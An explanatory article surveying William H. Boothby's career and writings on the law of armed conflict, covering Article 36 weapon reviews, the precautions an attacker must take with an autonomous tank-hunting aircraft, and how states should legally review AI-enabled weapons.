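# William H. Boothby on weapons law and autonomous weapons

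## Boothby's career, his books and the law they apply

William H. Boothby, who also publishes as Bill Boothby, is a British military lawyer and a retired air commodore of the Royal Air Force (RAF). He specialises in the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which governs how states and armed groups fight. Since about 2007 he has written about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human supervising each attack decision. He asks whether armed forces can use such weapons and still obey rules that states wrote with human soldiers in mind. He generally holds that existing law applies to these weapons as it does to any others, and that the difficulty is working out what it requires when they are used.

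### Thirty years as a service lawyer

Boothby spent three decades in the RAF's Legal Branch and left in July 2011 as Deputy Director of Legal Services. The author's note to his *The Law of Targeting* (2012) lists postings in Germany, Cyprus, Hong Kong and Croatia, and a seat on the editorial board of the British manual on the law of armed conflict. He also led the team of lawyers from the three services that set up the United Kingdom's system for the legal review of weapons, as Kowalczewska (2016) recounts in *William H. Boothby, Weapons Law and The Law of Armed Conflict*. That job matters most for his later writing on how governments should vet new weapons, because it gave him knowledge of the procedure that few academics have. It may also make him readier than an outsider to trust the procedure.

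In 2009 he took a doctorate in international law at the Europa-Universität Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), and his thesis became his first book. He also sat on several expert groups that try to state the law where treaties are vague or old. Their manuals and guidance do not bind states, but military lawyers consult them. One group dealt with direct participation in hostilities, the question of when civilians who join in the fighting lose their protection from attack. Others produced manuals on air and missile warfare, cyber warfare (the Tallinn Manual of 2013) and peace operations.

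Boothby first dealt with autonomous aircraft in the air and missile group. In *Bill Boothby on his new book "AI Warfare and the Law"* (2025), he recalls that his main task there was to write a paper on the law for weather aircraft, unmanned aerial vehicles and unmanned combat aircraft. While writing it, he noticed that researchers were already working on autonomous operation of the two unmanned kinds, so he included the subject. When he presented the paper to the full group around 2007, his remarks met with "a modicum of bemusement". By 2014, states were discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

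In retirement, Boothby is a visiting professor at the University of Johannesburg and an associate fellow of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's profile *Air Commodore William Boothby*, he also co-chairs its working group on norms and governance for AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders would order the use of nuclear weapons. He has also written a book on nuclear weapons law with the German international lawyer Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg.

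### Article 36

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, contains the main modern rules on weapons and attacks. Its Article 36, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces in *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, creates the duty of weapon review for any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one, it must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other rule of international law that applies to that state.

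Under this wording, the duty begins with study, so it applies in peacetime as well as in war. It also covers acquisition, so a government that buys a missile abroad must review it, whatever the seller's lawyers have concluded. The word "method" extends the duty to new ways of fighting as well as new hardware. Each state measures a weapon against the rules that apply to it, so two states can review the same weapon honestly and reach opposite results. For example, a party to the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions must reject a cluster bomb that falls under the ban, while a state outside the treaty has to examine the same bomb under the general rules only.

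The ICRC recommends that states carry out the review as early as possible, and in any case before they use the weapon, and holds that the reviewers' finding must affect procurement. Reviewers may approve the weapon, stop it, require changes to its design or restrict how forces use it. The phrase "in some or all circumstances" allows for such restrictions.

Article 36 is a treaty provision, so it binds only the parties to the Protocol. The vast majority of states are parties, as the ICRC notes in its factsheet *Legal Review of New Weapons*, but the United States and Israel are not. Lawyers have looked for a wider basis for the duty to review weapons. Damian Copeland, an Australian specialist in weapon reviews, traces it to either Article 36 or customary international law, which binds states through their general practice rather than through a treaty. In *Legal review of new technology weapons*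 (2014), he calls the duty a natural consequence of the old principle that a state's choice of weapons is not unlimited. Boothby, in *New Technologies and the Law in War and Peace*, writes of an obligation of "all States" to check the weapons they acquire against the rules that bind them. A wider basis matters in practice because a country outside the Protocol can have a large programme of autonomous weapons.

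### Weapons law and targeting law

Boothby's books rely on a distinction between weapons law and targeting law. Weapons law determines which weapons a state may use at all. Its rules, in Boothby's definition as quoted by Kowalczewska, "essentially prohibit certain weapons or associated technologies" and limit when forces may use others. Targeting law governs whom and what forces may attack and how much care they must take.

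Weapons law bans poison gas, so a commander may not fire a nerve agent shell at enemy tanks, even though the tanks are a lawful target. Targeting law applies even when the weapon is lawful. A pilot who aims an ordinary high-explosive bomb at a street market with nothing military in it violates the principle of distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.

Apart from bans on particular weapons, weapons law has two general tests. The first protects combatants by forbidding weapons that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The second protects civilians by forbidding indiscriminate weapons. Lawfare's 2015 review, *"Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict," by William Boothby*, credits him with a careful account of a distinction that military lawyers have long drawn within the second test. A weapon that is indiscriminate as such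 is unlawful everywhere, but if a weapon is indiscriminate only in certain uses on certain battlefields, the law forbids only those uses.

Boothby also insists that a reviewer should judge a weapon by the purpose it was designed for, not by every effect it could conceivably have. He faults the ICRC's study of customary law for referring to "foreseeable use" in its treatment of exploding bullets. He would look instead at the bullet's normal effect when soldiers use it as its designers intended. As Kowalczewska explains, the worry is that one ill-judged attack with a legal weapon could otherwise lead people to think the weapon itself is illegal.

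This works well for a rifle, because the soldier picks the target, so a reviewer can approve the rifle and leave targeting law to the soldier. An autonomous weapon picks targets itself, so a bad choice of target may be the weapon working as built rather than misuse. The problem appears in Boothby (2025), *AI Warfare and the Law*, the slides for a talk he gave in Brussels that December. They put the question of whether anyone, such as an operator, can apply targeting law under the heading of weapons law. Boothby has worked for years on what a reviewer should do about this problem, in most detail in his latest book.

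### The books, from 2009 to 2016

*Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2009) is Boothby's published doctoral thesis. He asks which weapons the law forbids, which it restricts, and how a state can determine whether a new weapon falls into either group. He begins with the law's history and sources, sets out the general tests, and then goes through weapon types one by one. He ends by arguing, according to Lawfare's summary, that the existing framework can regulate emerging technology. The book came out after armed drones had become a public issue but before the controversy over autonomous weapons, so he had adopted this position before there was a campaign against them.

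The second edition, published in 2016, added technologies from the seven years since the first, including cyber weapons, remotely controlled and autonomous systems, nanotechnology and metamaterials. Kowalczewska calls the work a "Bible" of its field, but complains that such an experienced lawyer does not propose how the law should change. She also writes that he takes no clear position on the role of morality in judging weapons, though states and campaigners constantly invoke it in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. She partly excuses him because he argues in the book that the most ambitious treaties are not always the best and may lead states to disregard the law. Her description of the book is fair. Boothby writes for officials who have to decide about a weapon under existing law, and he offers little to a reader who wants to know whether machines should kill people at all.

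*The Law of Targeting* (2012) is the companion to Boothby's book on which weapons are lawful. It covers whom and what an armed force may attack with them, and how careful it must be. Oxford University Press's description mentions unmanned platforms, cyber attacks, human shields and the level of care the law requires in a bombing campaign. One section deals with unmanned aircraft that fire their weapons autonomously. There Boothby makes his best-known argument, about the precautions an attacker must take when such an aircraft searches for tanks. He closes by asking whether the law of targeting is adequate and whether it has a future.

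Boothby took a broader view in two publications of 2014. In one of them, *Conflict Law*, he asks how far new weapons, human rights law and new actors are straining the established rules. The new actors include the advocacy organisations that had pushed through the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines and were turning to autonomous weapons. He had already remarked on their influence at the end of his 2009 book. The publisher's page lists automated and autonomous attack, the depersonalisation of warfare, detention and the modern media among the topics of *Conflict Law*. For each topic, Boothby explains the current law and then identifies exactly where the problem lies. On cyber warfare, for instance, he examines what the existing rules on deception mean for certain operations. The publisher presents the book as proof of the "continuing relevance of established rules", which fairly describes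 most of his writing.

The other is a short chapter, "The Legal Challenges of New Technologies: An Overview". It appears near the front of *New Technologies and the Law of Armed Conflict*, which the international lawyers Hitoshi Nasu and Robert McLaughlin edited after a workshop at the Australian National University in September 2012. Boothby surveys the law before other contributors take up cyber operations, outer space, nanotechnology and unmanned systems one by one. An American, Jeffrey Thurnher, wrote the chapter on autonomous weapons. McLaughlin and Nasu's *Introduction* starts from the premise that nobody can understand how a technology affects warfare without knowing its specific characteristics. Boothby later organized a whole book around that premise.

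### War and peace side by side

That book is *New Technologies and the Law in War and Peace*, which he edited and for which he wrote seven of the fifteen chapters. Most people cite it as a 2018 book, but the imprint page gives 2019. He finished the text on 15 April 2018. He had the idea while working on the second edition of the weapons book, where he had considered each technology only for its use in fighting, although many also had civilian uses. Radar, for example, moved from military use in the Second World War to civil aviation. More recently, Boothby observes, armed forces have tended to adapt inventions paid for by consumer markets.

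The same technology therefore falls under different law depending on who uses it and when. The law of armed conflict takes precedence in hostilities, while domestic law and human rights law mainly govern its use in peacetime. Boothby thinks that a lawyer who considers only one of these standpoints risks a "potentially distorted view", and that each side might learn from the other's approach.

Part I sets out the law. Boothby explains the rules on weapons in one chapter and the rules on the conduct of hostilities in the next, following his usual division, and McLaughlin adds a chapter on military technology outside armed conflict, with Australian law as the example. The ten chapters of Part II each take up a technology, or an aspect of one:

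- cyber capabilities
- highly automated and autonomous systems
- human enhancement, with one chapter on the technology and its ethics and another on the law
- "human degradation", meaning techniques that impair people
- nanomaterials
- naval technologies
- outer space
- synthetic brain technologies
- biometrics, the identification of people by bodily features

In Part III Boothby draws the chapters together and asks whether the technologies, and the bodies of law around them, are converging.

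Boothby wrote the chapter on autonomy himself. About two thirds of it is military: definitions, the application of existing law, the human part in autonomous operations, and whether states need new rules. He then turns to civil aviation, surgery and driverless cars, fields in which a machine's error can kill people in peacetime and in which regulators and courts have had to decide how much to leave to the machine. Unlike a soldier using an autonomous weapon, a surgeon using a robot is trying to keep the person in front of them alive, and no enemy is trying to deceive the equipment. But in both cases somebody must decide how far to rely on a system whose workings its user may not understand. Judging by the table of contents of *New Technologies and the Law in War and Peace*, Boothby seems to have carried out the comparison most fully for biometrics, where he compares military and commercial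 uses, then the law on each, and asks what can be learned from the two.

Boothby does not claim to have found a formula, and writes that the book, if anything, tends to show that "one size does not fit all". In *How Law and Autonomy (Should) Interact in War and Peace* (2019), a reviewer for the international law blog Opinio Juris found the discussion of autonomous weapons very detailed but wanted more depth on weapon reviews. The reviewer pointed out that front-line technicians will almost certainly be unable to understand the code behind such a weapon's decisions. The Article 36 review should have dealt with this earlier, but that is little comfort because lawyers have long doubted how well such reviews work.

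### AI Warfare and the Law

Boothby's most recent book on the subject is *AI Warfare and the Law*, published on 14 January 2025 as volume 104 of *International Law Studies*, the journal of the US Naval War College's Stockton Center. It is free online. In late 2023 Boothby read a doctoral thesis by Jonathan Kwik for review and concluded that the field needed another book. He writes that the discussion so far had been "somewhat generalised", and names his own paper for the air and missile group as a prime example. Some biographies, including the one beneath Boothby's own account of the book, date it to January 2024, which cannot be right because he had first thought of it only a few months before.

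He sets himself eight questions. They cover what AI is and makes possible, the law on resorting to force, weapons law, targeting law, international criminal law, neutrality and the positions of states in Geneva. The last is whether it is enough to say that "the commander is always responsible". He had heard that reply from too many conference speakers and thinks it over-simplifies, so in part of the book he traces responsibility back along the supply chain to the people who design, buy and test a weapon. In another part he breaks the legal rules down into the capabilities an AI system would need before a force could use it lawfully.

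According to its abstract, *AI Warfare and the Law* contains "the author's proposed answers". Boothby seems to be responding to the old complaint that he kept his opinions to himself, but his answers concern existing law. Van Coller (2025), in *'AI Warfare and the Law' by Bill Boothby*, reports that Boothby considers new law in the near future probably unrealistic and supports neither an absolute ban nor unrestricted development. Van Coller also notes that the analysis is mainly from NATO's perspective. Boothby does not claim to have identified every capability that an AI system must have, and he asks readers to send corrections and additions.

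## An autonomous aircraft searching for tanks: what targeting law requires

Boothby's *The Law of Targeting* and his article *Some legal challenges posed by remote attack* (2013) both discuss an unsupervised aircraft that searches for tanks. He wrote the article for *New technologies and warfare*, the Summer 2012 issue of the International Review of the Red Cross. Engineers program the aircraft with the recognisable features of a kind of military object, such as a tank, an artillery piece or an armoured personnel carrier. Commanders then send it to search an area, and it attacks when its sensors find something that matches those features closely enough.

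No treaty or customary rule specifically forbids this, as Boothby said in a September 2011 talk at San Remo, published in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies*. The aircraft therefore has to satisfy the general rules on attacks, and the demanding ones are the precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I.

### The precautions and who must take them

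Under Article 57, an attacker must:

- take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects in all military operations
- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians
- refrain from launching an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage
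- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive
- give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit
- choose, among targets offering a similar military advantage, the one that endangers civilians least

Boothby considers these duties largely customary, so they also bind states outside the Protocol.

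Boothby thinks a machine may be able to handle verification. Telling a tank from a lorry means comparing sensor data with a stored description, and if the technology does this adequately, the attacker may have met the duty to verify. But minimising harm and judging whether it would be excessive require someone to weigh a destroyed tank against, say, the family in the house beside it. In 2011 Boothby knew of no machine that could do this. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that the use of AI in military operations is now mechanising the indeterminate parts of distinction, proportionality and precautions. If so, armed forces are already trying to use machines for judgments he doubted machines could make.

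An attacker might argue that the evaluative duties do not apply when no human is there to perform them. Article 57 requires only "feasible" verification and "feasible" care in the choice of weapons. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in January 1998, it declared that it reads the word as "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Boothby relies on this reading, which lets a commander count military factors when deciding how much checking the law requires. But a commander could also try to exploit it by arguing that an aircraft with nobody aboard and nobody watching cannot make evaluations, so making them was not practicable and the duty did not apply.

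Boothby rejects this, partly because the commander had other ways of making the attack. A crewed or remotely piloted aircraft could have taken the precautions, so they were impossible only because of the weapon the commander chose. He concludes that all the precautions apply. His reason is weaker where no alternative exists, for instance where jamming cuts the link to remotely piloted aircraft and air defences keep crewed aircraft out. Even then, the proportionality rule still applies, because the duty to refrain from an excessive attack does not depend on what is feasible.

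The wording of Article 57 offers a second way to avoid its main duties, which fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Boothby admitted at San Remo that with such an aircraft "nobody decides upon nor plans the particular attack", but he answered that people still plan the deployment and commanders still decide when and in what circumstances the aircraft flies, so the duties fall on them. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, supports this from the drafting history. Several delegations, including Switzerland's, worried that the phrase would burden junior officers, but a large majority wanted a single provision to cover every level of command. Jensen also borrows the researcher Merel Ekelhof's example of a fighter pilot who bombs through cloud without ever seeing the target, relying on colleagues who checked it beforehand. The comparison supports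 Boothby's answer, although those colleagues checked one particular target, while the planners of an autonomous mission know only what kind of target the aircraft will look for.

### Making the judgement before take-off

Boothby's central claim is that planners can sometimes make the evaluative judgements in advance. They may have pattern-of-life data, which record where civilians usually are and when, and can use them to estimate the deaths, injuries and damage to expect when an aircraft with a given weapons load attacks a given class of target in a set area and period. He says they will also know the military advantage, because they chose the class of target. They can then decide whether the weapons keep the harm low enough and whether the remaining harm would be excessive.

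The claim about military advantage is less obvious than he makes it sound. Destroying a tank that is leading an assault gives a greater advantage than destroying one that has broken down behind the lines, and the planners do not know which the aircraft will find. In a second declaration on ratification, the United Kingdom said, as did other states, that "military advantage" means the advantage from the attack considered as a whole. Boothby infers that the proportionality assessment covers more than a single strike on a single object, so planners can assess the sortie rather than each tank. This makes their task manageable, but the result then depends heavily on where "the attack" begins and ends, because the more widely a planner defines it, the more easily a large total advantage outweighs one very harmful strike.

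Suppose, with invented figures, that planners send an aircraft with four small missiles to look for tanks in a desert area 20 kilometres square, between two and six in the morning. Three weeks of surveillance have shown no civilians there except herders, who use a well in the north-east corner after sunrise. The planners exclude the area around the well and end the mission before the herders arrive. A strike on any tank in the permitted area during those four hours should then harm no civilians, so the planners' judgement the evening before covers every attack the aircraft could make.

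If the same mission is flown over a city, the sensors may recognise tanks just as well, but the planners cannot tell which tank the aircraft will attack. One stands in a walled depot, another is beside a block of flats and a third is driving past a hospital. The expected civilian deaths range from none to dozens, so the planners cannot judge whether the harm would be excessive. They also cannot choose a smaller warhead for the tank by the flats or wait for the third tank to move away from the hospital. On Boothby's analysis, the decision to launch breaches Article 57, even if the aircraft destroys only the tank in the depot.

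Boothby gives deserts, remote steppe and remote stretches of sea as the most likely places for a lawful mission. His test, though, is whether planners can predict the harm "with acceptable assurance", so a desert that refugees were crossing would fail. He would also allow a mission over a less remote area, perhaps an evacuated town, if the data clearly showed that civilians would be absent.

The setting also affects the part of the job that Boothby would leave to the machine. Charles Trumbull, a former US State Department lawyer, shows this with an imaginary weapon in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The weapon correctly identifies 99 percent of enemy armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If two armoured vehicles and forty school buses came within its view, it would probably attack both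 vehicles and about four of the buses. Over empty desert, the same software would hit no buses. So whether a system "adequately" distinguishes tanks from civilian vehicles depends on what else will be on the ground.

Trumbull suggests flying the weapon at night, when the buses are empty, keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, and letting the operator choose a smaller munition. Boothby wants planners to make choices like these. They can make a poor recognition system acceptable in some places, but only if the designers have given operators the necessary controls.

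### When circumstances change after launch

Pattern-of-life data describe the past, so they cannot show a column of refugees that enters the search area an hour after take-off. The pilot of a crewed aircraft who saw the refugees would have to break off the attack. Boothby notes that the British military manual places the duty to cancel on those carrying out the attack, but an unsupervised aircraft has no such person. His argument is weakest here, because the 2012 article requires autonomous attacks to satisfy every precaution, including cancellation, but its discussion of autonomy explains only how planners might meet the evaluative rules beforehand.

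At San Remo in 2011, Boothby described two ways to keep a person involved. The person could stay "in the loop", receiving information about the target area and deciding whether each attack goes ahead, or could monitor the aircraft and countermand its decisions where necessary. Either arrangement would meet the difficulty, but the aircraft would no longer be attacking unsupervised. For a truly autonomous mission, he suggested precautions at the planning stage that would "hold good" throughout the search "to an acceptable level of confidence". He added that future technology might help if it enabled the aircraft to detect a material change in the target area. The British Ministry of Defence was more cautious. Boothby reported that it expected to keep a human in the loop for the foreseeable future, given the state of target recognition and the cluttered battlefields it foresaw.

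Relying on precautions to remain valid throughout the search means predicting that nobody will need to cancel the attack. That prediction is reasonable for four hours over an empty desert, but less so with every further hour. It also leaves open what happens if the prediction is wrong. The duty to cancel arises when "it becomes clear" that an attack would be unlawful, which cannot become clear to anyone if nobody is watching. Concluding that the duty therefore never arises would reward an attacker for not looking, and it fits badly with Boothby's view that commanders cannot plead impossibility when their choice of weapon created it.

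Boothby described the aircraft differently when he returned to San Remo in September 2014 to give a talk, later printed in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Conduct of Hostilities*. He followed British doctrine, which separates automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system follows predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can generally predict what it will do. An autonomous system can understand a higher-level intention and choose its own course of action, so its individual actions may be unpredictable. On these definitions, an aircraft that is programmed with both its targets and its method of attack is automated. Boothby still thought it could be lawful over deserts and remote seas, and still expected trouble in crowded, rapidly changing cities. He also said that, for now, states should reject offensive autonomous weapons when they review them.

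Boothby's view of the tank-hunting aircraft hardly changed, although his use of the word "autonomous" might suggest that he had reversed himself. His new distinction is hard to maintain, because the weapon that worried him in 2014 was a drone like the Reaper using autonomous technology to select its target and method of attack, and the aircraft of 2012 also selected which tank to attack. His remarks on human override are more useful. A supervisor with a "red card" satisfies the law only if they have enough information to make a sensible decision and their duties leave room for proper oversight. An operator watching twenty aircraft might have neither the information nor the time.

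Jensen finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves targeting judgements to humans. He accepts that nobody can recall a shell or some missiles after firing, and that the law has long allowed this. But he holds that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the evidence for doing so comes from outside or from its own sensors. He treats this ability partly as a design requirement for weapon reviewers to test.

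The two positions fit together only if the attack starts when the aircraft releases its missile, not when it takes off. If the attack started at take-off, the aircraft would be like a shell in flight and the attacker could do nothing more. That comparison is hard to accept for a weapon that stays in the air for hours. Israel's Harpy NG, which Jensen cites as an existing autonomous weapon, searches for enemy radars for up to nine hours. Trumbull imagines a weapon that looks for tanks over 100 square miles for 24 hours. It might find a tank in an open field where fighting is under way, or find the same tank later in a town, so a single mission could include both of Boothby's settings. The ICRC has proposed legal limits on the duration, area and scale of use of such weapons. These limits would make a surprise less likely, but they would not enable anyone to call off the attack if a surprise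 occurred.

Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, gives the best argument for treating the launch as the decisive moment. He reasons that an attack in law is an act, and machines do not act. They "execute processes" for the people who deploy them, so everything after deployment resembles a guided missile following its program. This supports Boothby's focus on the planners, but it does not remove the duty to cancel. If only humans attack, then only humans can call an attack off, and they need some way to learn that circumstances have changed and to stop the weapon. Boothby's planning-stage argument is convincing for short missions over places where change is unlikely. For longer missions or busier places, the attacker needs a properly informed supervisor or an aircraft that can detect the change and abort.

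### Attacks on people

The discussion so far concerns objects that are military by nature and fairly easy for a machine to recognise. Wood calls the core of distinction for such targets a "rather straightforward exercise in object recognition". He argues that the risk of an anti-tank weapon mistaking construction vehicles for tanks can make its use near a building site unlawful without making the weapon itself unlawful.

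In 2012 Boothby knew of no technology that could tell soldiers from civilians. He wanted a machine that could do this with acceptable reliability, and that also enabled the evaluative judgements about minimising harm and proportionality, before he would discuss autonomous attacks on people. He therefore thought the rules on precautions excluded such attacks, "for the time being at least".

Machines now meet part of the requirement. According to Wood, they can match clothing to an enemy uniform, and some autonomous platforms already recognise signs of surrender such as laying down arms and raising hands. Whether they can recognise a soldier too badly wounded to fight depends on their sensors and their distance from the fighting. He accepts that when fighters wear no uniform, it is practically impossible for humans or machines to tell them from civilians until fighting starts. A cautious program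 would have to treat a lookout, or somebody directing mortar fire by telephone, as a civilian unless it had conclusive evidence otherwise. The vast majority of autonomous weapons in use or under development attack equipment rather than people.

Boothby's exclusion is therefore open to challenge where uniformed troops are fighting far from civilians, since planners could make the evaluative judgements there much as they do for tanks. It is much harder to challenge where civilians are present. Wood tries to do so by imagining an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians working alongside the soldiers. He assumes the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver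 for a pistol. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone, and must prefer it to the bomb, because it kills fewer civilians.

The obvious objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, while the drone selects the cleaner as a target. Wood replies that the commander directs both weapons at the same lawful target, the command centre. That is what the commander intends, but the drone also checks each person it meets, and Boothby would let a machine take over that check only if it could do it adequately. A force that knew its drone mistook mops for rifles would struggle to show that it had done everything feasible to verify its targets. But using the bomb instead would kill all the civilians in the building.

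## Reviewing an autonomous weapon before it enters service

Before a state buys a drone, it should find out whether the drone mistakes harmless objects, such as mops, for rifles. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026), Russell Buchan, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, gives the example of a defence ministry that wants to buy an unmanned ground vehicle armed with a machine gun. The vehicle picks its targets by pre-programmed criteria and fires at them. The ministry's lawyers must approve the vehicle, reject it or attach conditions.

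The lawyers first have to decide what counts as the weapon. The gun would easily pass review on its own, but Buchan counts sensors and software as part of the weapon when an attack depends on them. He treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon because it links every step from detecting a rocket to firing the interceptor. By the same reasoning, the lawyers have to examine the vehicle's cameras and target-recognition software along with its gun. They will need the maker's training records and test results, and probably engineers to explain them.

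Buchan would also require legal review of software that only recommends targets to people, because he considers it a "means of warfare". He includes Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which suggested people and buildings to attack in Gaza. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so whether its lawyers examine such software may depend on whether it is classified as one of these.

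### The ordinary tests

Boothby sets out his criteria in *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare* (2013). The article is about hostile software, but he begins from principles that apply to every weapon.

Boothby starts with the rule against superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering. The reviewer weighs the injuries the weapon normally causes against the military advantage it generally gives when used as its designers intended. Boothby prefers the wording of the original Pentagon directive on weapon reviews, under which the reviewer also looks at comparable lawful weapons and asks whether the suffering is "manifestly disproportionate" to the weapon's military effectiveness. An autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that fires standard bullets passes this test because it wounds people as any other machine gun does.

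The next test is whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. A weapon fails if forces cannot direct it at a specific military objective, or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. Germany's Second World War V2 rockets are the usual example. In this vehicle, software directs the machine gun instead of a soldier. If the software cannot tell soldiers from farmers, nobody can direct the vehicle at soldiers where both are present, though it might be lawful on a front line that every civilian has left. The reviewer therefore cannot finish this test without knowing where the army means to use the vehicle. Boothby accepts this for cyber weapons, and wants the reviewer to consider whether the wider context of use makes the weapon indiscriminate.

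The review must also cover damage to the environment. Additional Protocol I forbids means of warfare that are intended or expected to cause environmental damage that is "widespread, long-term and severe", and all three conditions must be met. A separate 1976 treaty forbids hostile manipulation of natural processes if the effects meet any one of three similar conditions. Boothby discusses both among the rules for particular technologies, apart from the general principles that he calls customary. His example of a breach is software that makes the core of a nuclear power station ignite. Machine-gun fire could hardly do comparable damage, but a reviewer would have to consider the possibility for an autonomous missile whose permitted targets included chemical plants.

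Last, the reviewer checks the treaties on particular weapons. None deals specifically with AI, as Boothby noted in his Brussels talk, but some of the older bans can still catch an autonomous weapon:

- **Mines.** A mine is a munition on, under or near the ground that the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle sets off. An explosive charge that waits beside a path until its software recognises a soldier seems to fit this description. A state that has joined the ban on anti-personnel mines would probably have to reject it, however accurate the software.
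- **Blinding lasers.** Boothby says that software designed to point a laser into enemy soldiers' eyes would be unlawful, even if the laser has other uses.
- **Incendiary weapons.** Aircraft may not attack a military objective inside a concentration of civilians with incendiaries. A pilot can obey this rule by looking down. An autonomous aircraft would have to recognise such a concentration, or its planners would have to keep it away from one.

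### Targeting law inside the review

The rule on incendiaries governs how forces use a weapon, and a reviewer can usually leave questions of use to commanders and their legal advisers. Boothby noted in 2013 that this division of work does not work for cyber weapons. The effects of malware may depend so heavily on what the target computer is connected to that nobody can judge the malware's legality until the target is known. The commander's adviser then has to apply weapons law as well as targeting law.

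When no one decides on each attack an autonomous weapon makes, the reviewer has to deal with part of targeting law in advance. In *Highly Automated and Autonomous Technologies*, the sixth chapter of *New Technologies and the Law in War and Peace*, Boothby (2018) lists criteria for accepting such systems. He particularly stresses that it must be possible to carry out the duties of targeting law, such as taking precautions in attack.

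Planners can take some of these precautions before a mission, as with the aircraft searching for tanks, and a supervisor can take others during it, so the vehicle need not carry them all out itself. But the reviewer should be able to say who would take each one and how the vehicle allows it. The reviewer should ask, for example, whether an officer can confine the vehicle to a certain area and period, and what happens if the enemy jams the radio link just when a supervisor wants to stop it. If nobody could take a required precaution, the vehicle fails the review, even though its gun and bullets are lawful.

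A precaution that is possible on paper can still be unlikely in practice. Boothby recognises this danger and lists, among the significant problems, how to keep people experienced enough to intervene meaningfully when needed. An operator who has watched the vehicle work without incident for a year may not recognise when to stop it.

In *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Damian Copeland also brings targeting law into the review, proposing that reviewers apply weapons law together with whichever targeting rules bear on the weapon's autonomous functions. This helps the reviewer limit the task. If an officer chooses a building and the missile steers itself there, the autonomy concerns navigation, and the officer has applied the principle of distinction. If the missile chooses the building, the reviewer has to examine distinction too. Boothby's criterion applies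 to the weapon and the people around it as a whole, so a reviewer using it is less likely to miss a duty that neither fulfils, but has less guidance on where to start.

Buchan leaves more to the commander, who knows the battlefield. He wants the reviewer to attach conditions to the approval. Suppose tests show that the vehicle tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse when it travels fast over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can then give commanders a checklist to follow. This is sensible, and much of it is the planning that Boothby wants. But conditions help only with circumstances that someone can foresee or observe. A commander can apply "Do not use in heavy rain", but "Do not fire when the civilian harm would be excessive" leaves the judgement of what is excessive to the machine or to a commander who may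 not be watching.

### Swarms, hacking and deception

In his chapter, Boothby also assesses swarms, groups of unmanned craft operating together, under existing law like any other system. Buchan adds that attacking with a swarm of AI-enabled drones is a method of warfare in its own right, which a state must review. A state that has approved a drone for individual use must therefore still review its use in a swarm.

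Boothby considers how interference and deception affect the responsibility of the people involved. Buchan warns that a hacker might reprogram a weapon to attack civilians, or that someone might alter a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport. The second attack requires no access to the weapon. A reviewer who examines only the weapon's accuracy on unaltered images will miss both dangers.

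Boothby pointed out in Brussels that the operator may not know that anything is wrong. He asked whether AI systems involved in decisions to go to war indicate when they are working badly. The same question applies to the vehicle, since a supervisor cannot be expected to override a fault that the screen does not show.

### Whether removing people is unlawful in itself

Some critics would reject the vehicle before any of these tests, because no human being decides that a particular person should die. Boothby discusses this issue in "Dehumanization: Is There a Legal Problem Under Article 36?", his chapter in Heintschel von Heinegg, Frau and Singer's *Dehumanization of Warfare* (2018). He asks whether the depersonalisation of warfare raises legal issues in itself, and discusses how the ethical and legal questions relate. He then sets out the law that reviewers must follow and applies it to remotely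 piloted aircraft, autonomous weapons and cyber weapons. He gives remotely piloted aircraft about a page and the other two several pages each, which makes sense because a remote pilot still chooses the target and can apply targeting law in the ordinary way.

Article 36 requires a state to check a weapon against rules of international law, so a moral objection counts in the review only if some legal rule gives it effect. None of Boothby's ordinary tests refers to who, or what, decides to fire. By his criteria, the absence of a person makes a weapon unlawful only if it causes the weapon to fail some other legal requirement, for example because nobody can take the required precautions.

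Opponents of the vehicle might rely on the Martens clause, under which people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. If these were independent legal standards, a reviewer would have to ask whether killing by machine violates them, and Buchan accepts that the effect on autonomous weapons would be powerful. He rejects that reading because he finds that states' practice does not support it, and he would use the clause only to help interpret other rules. Two judges of the International Court of Justice took the wider view when they dissented in the court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, so the argument is respectable, but a ministry's reviewer is unlikely to adopt it alone.

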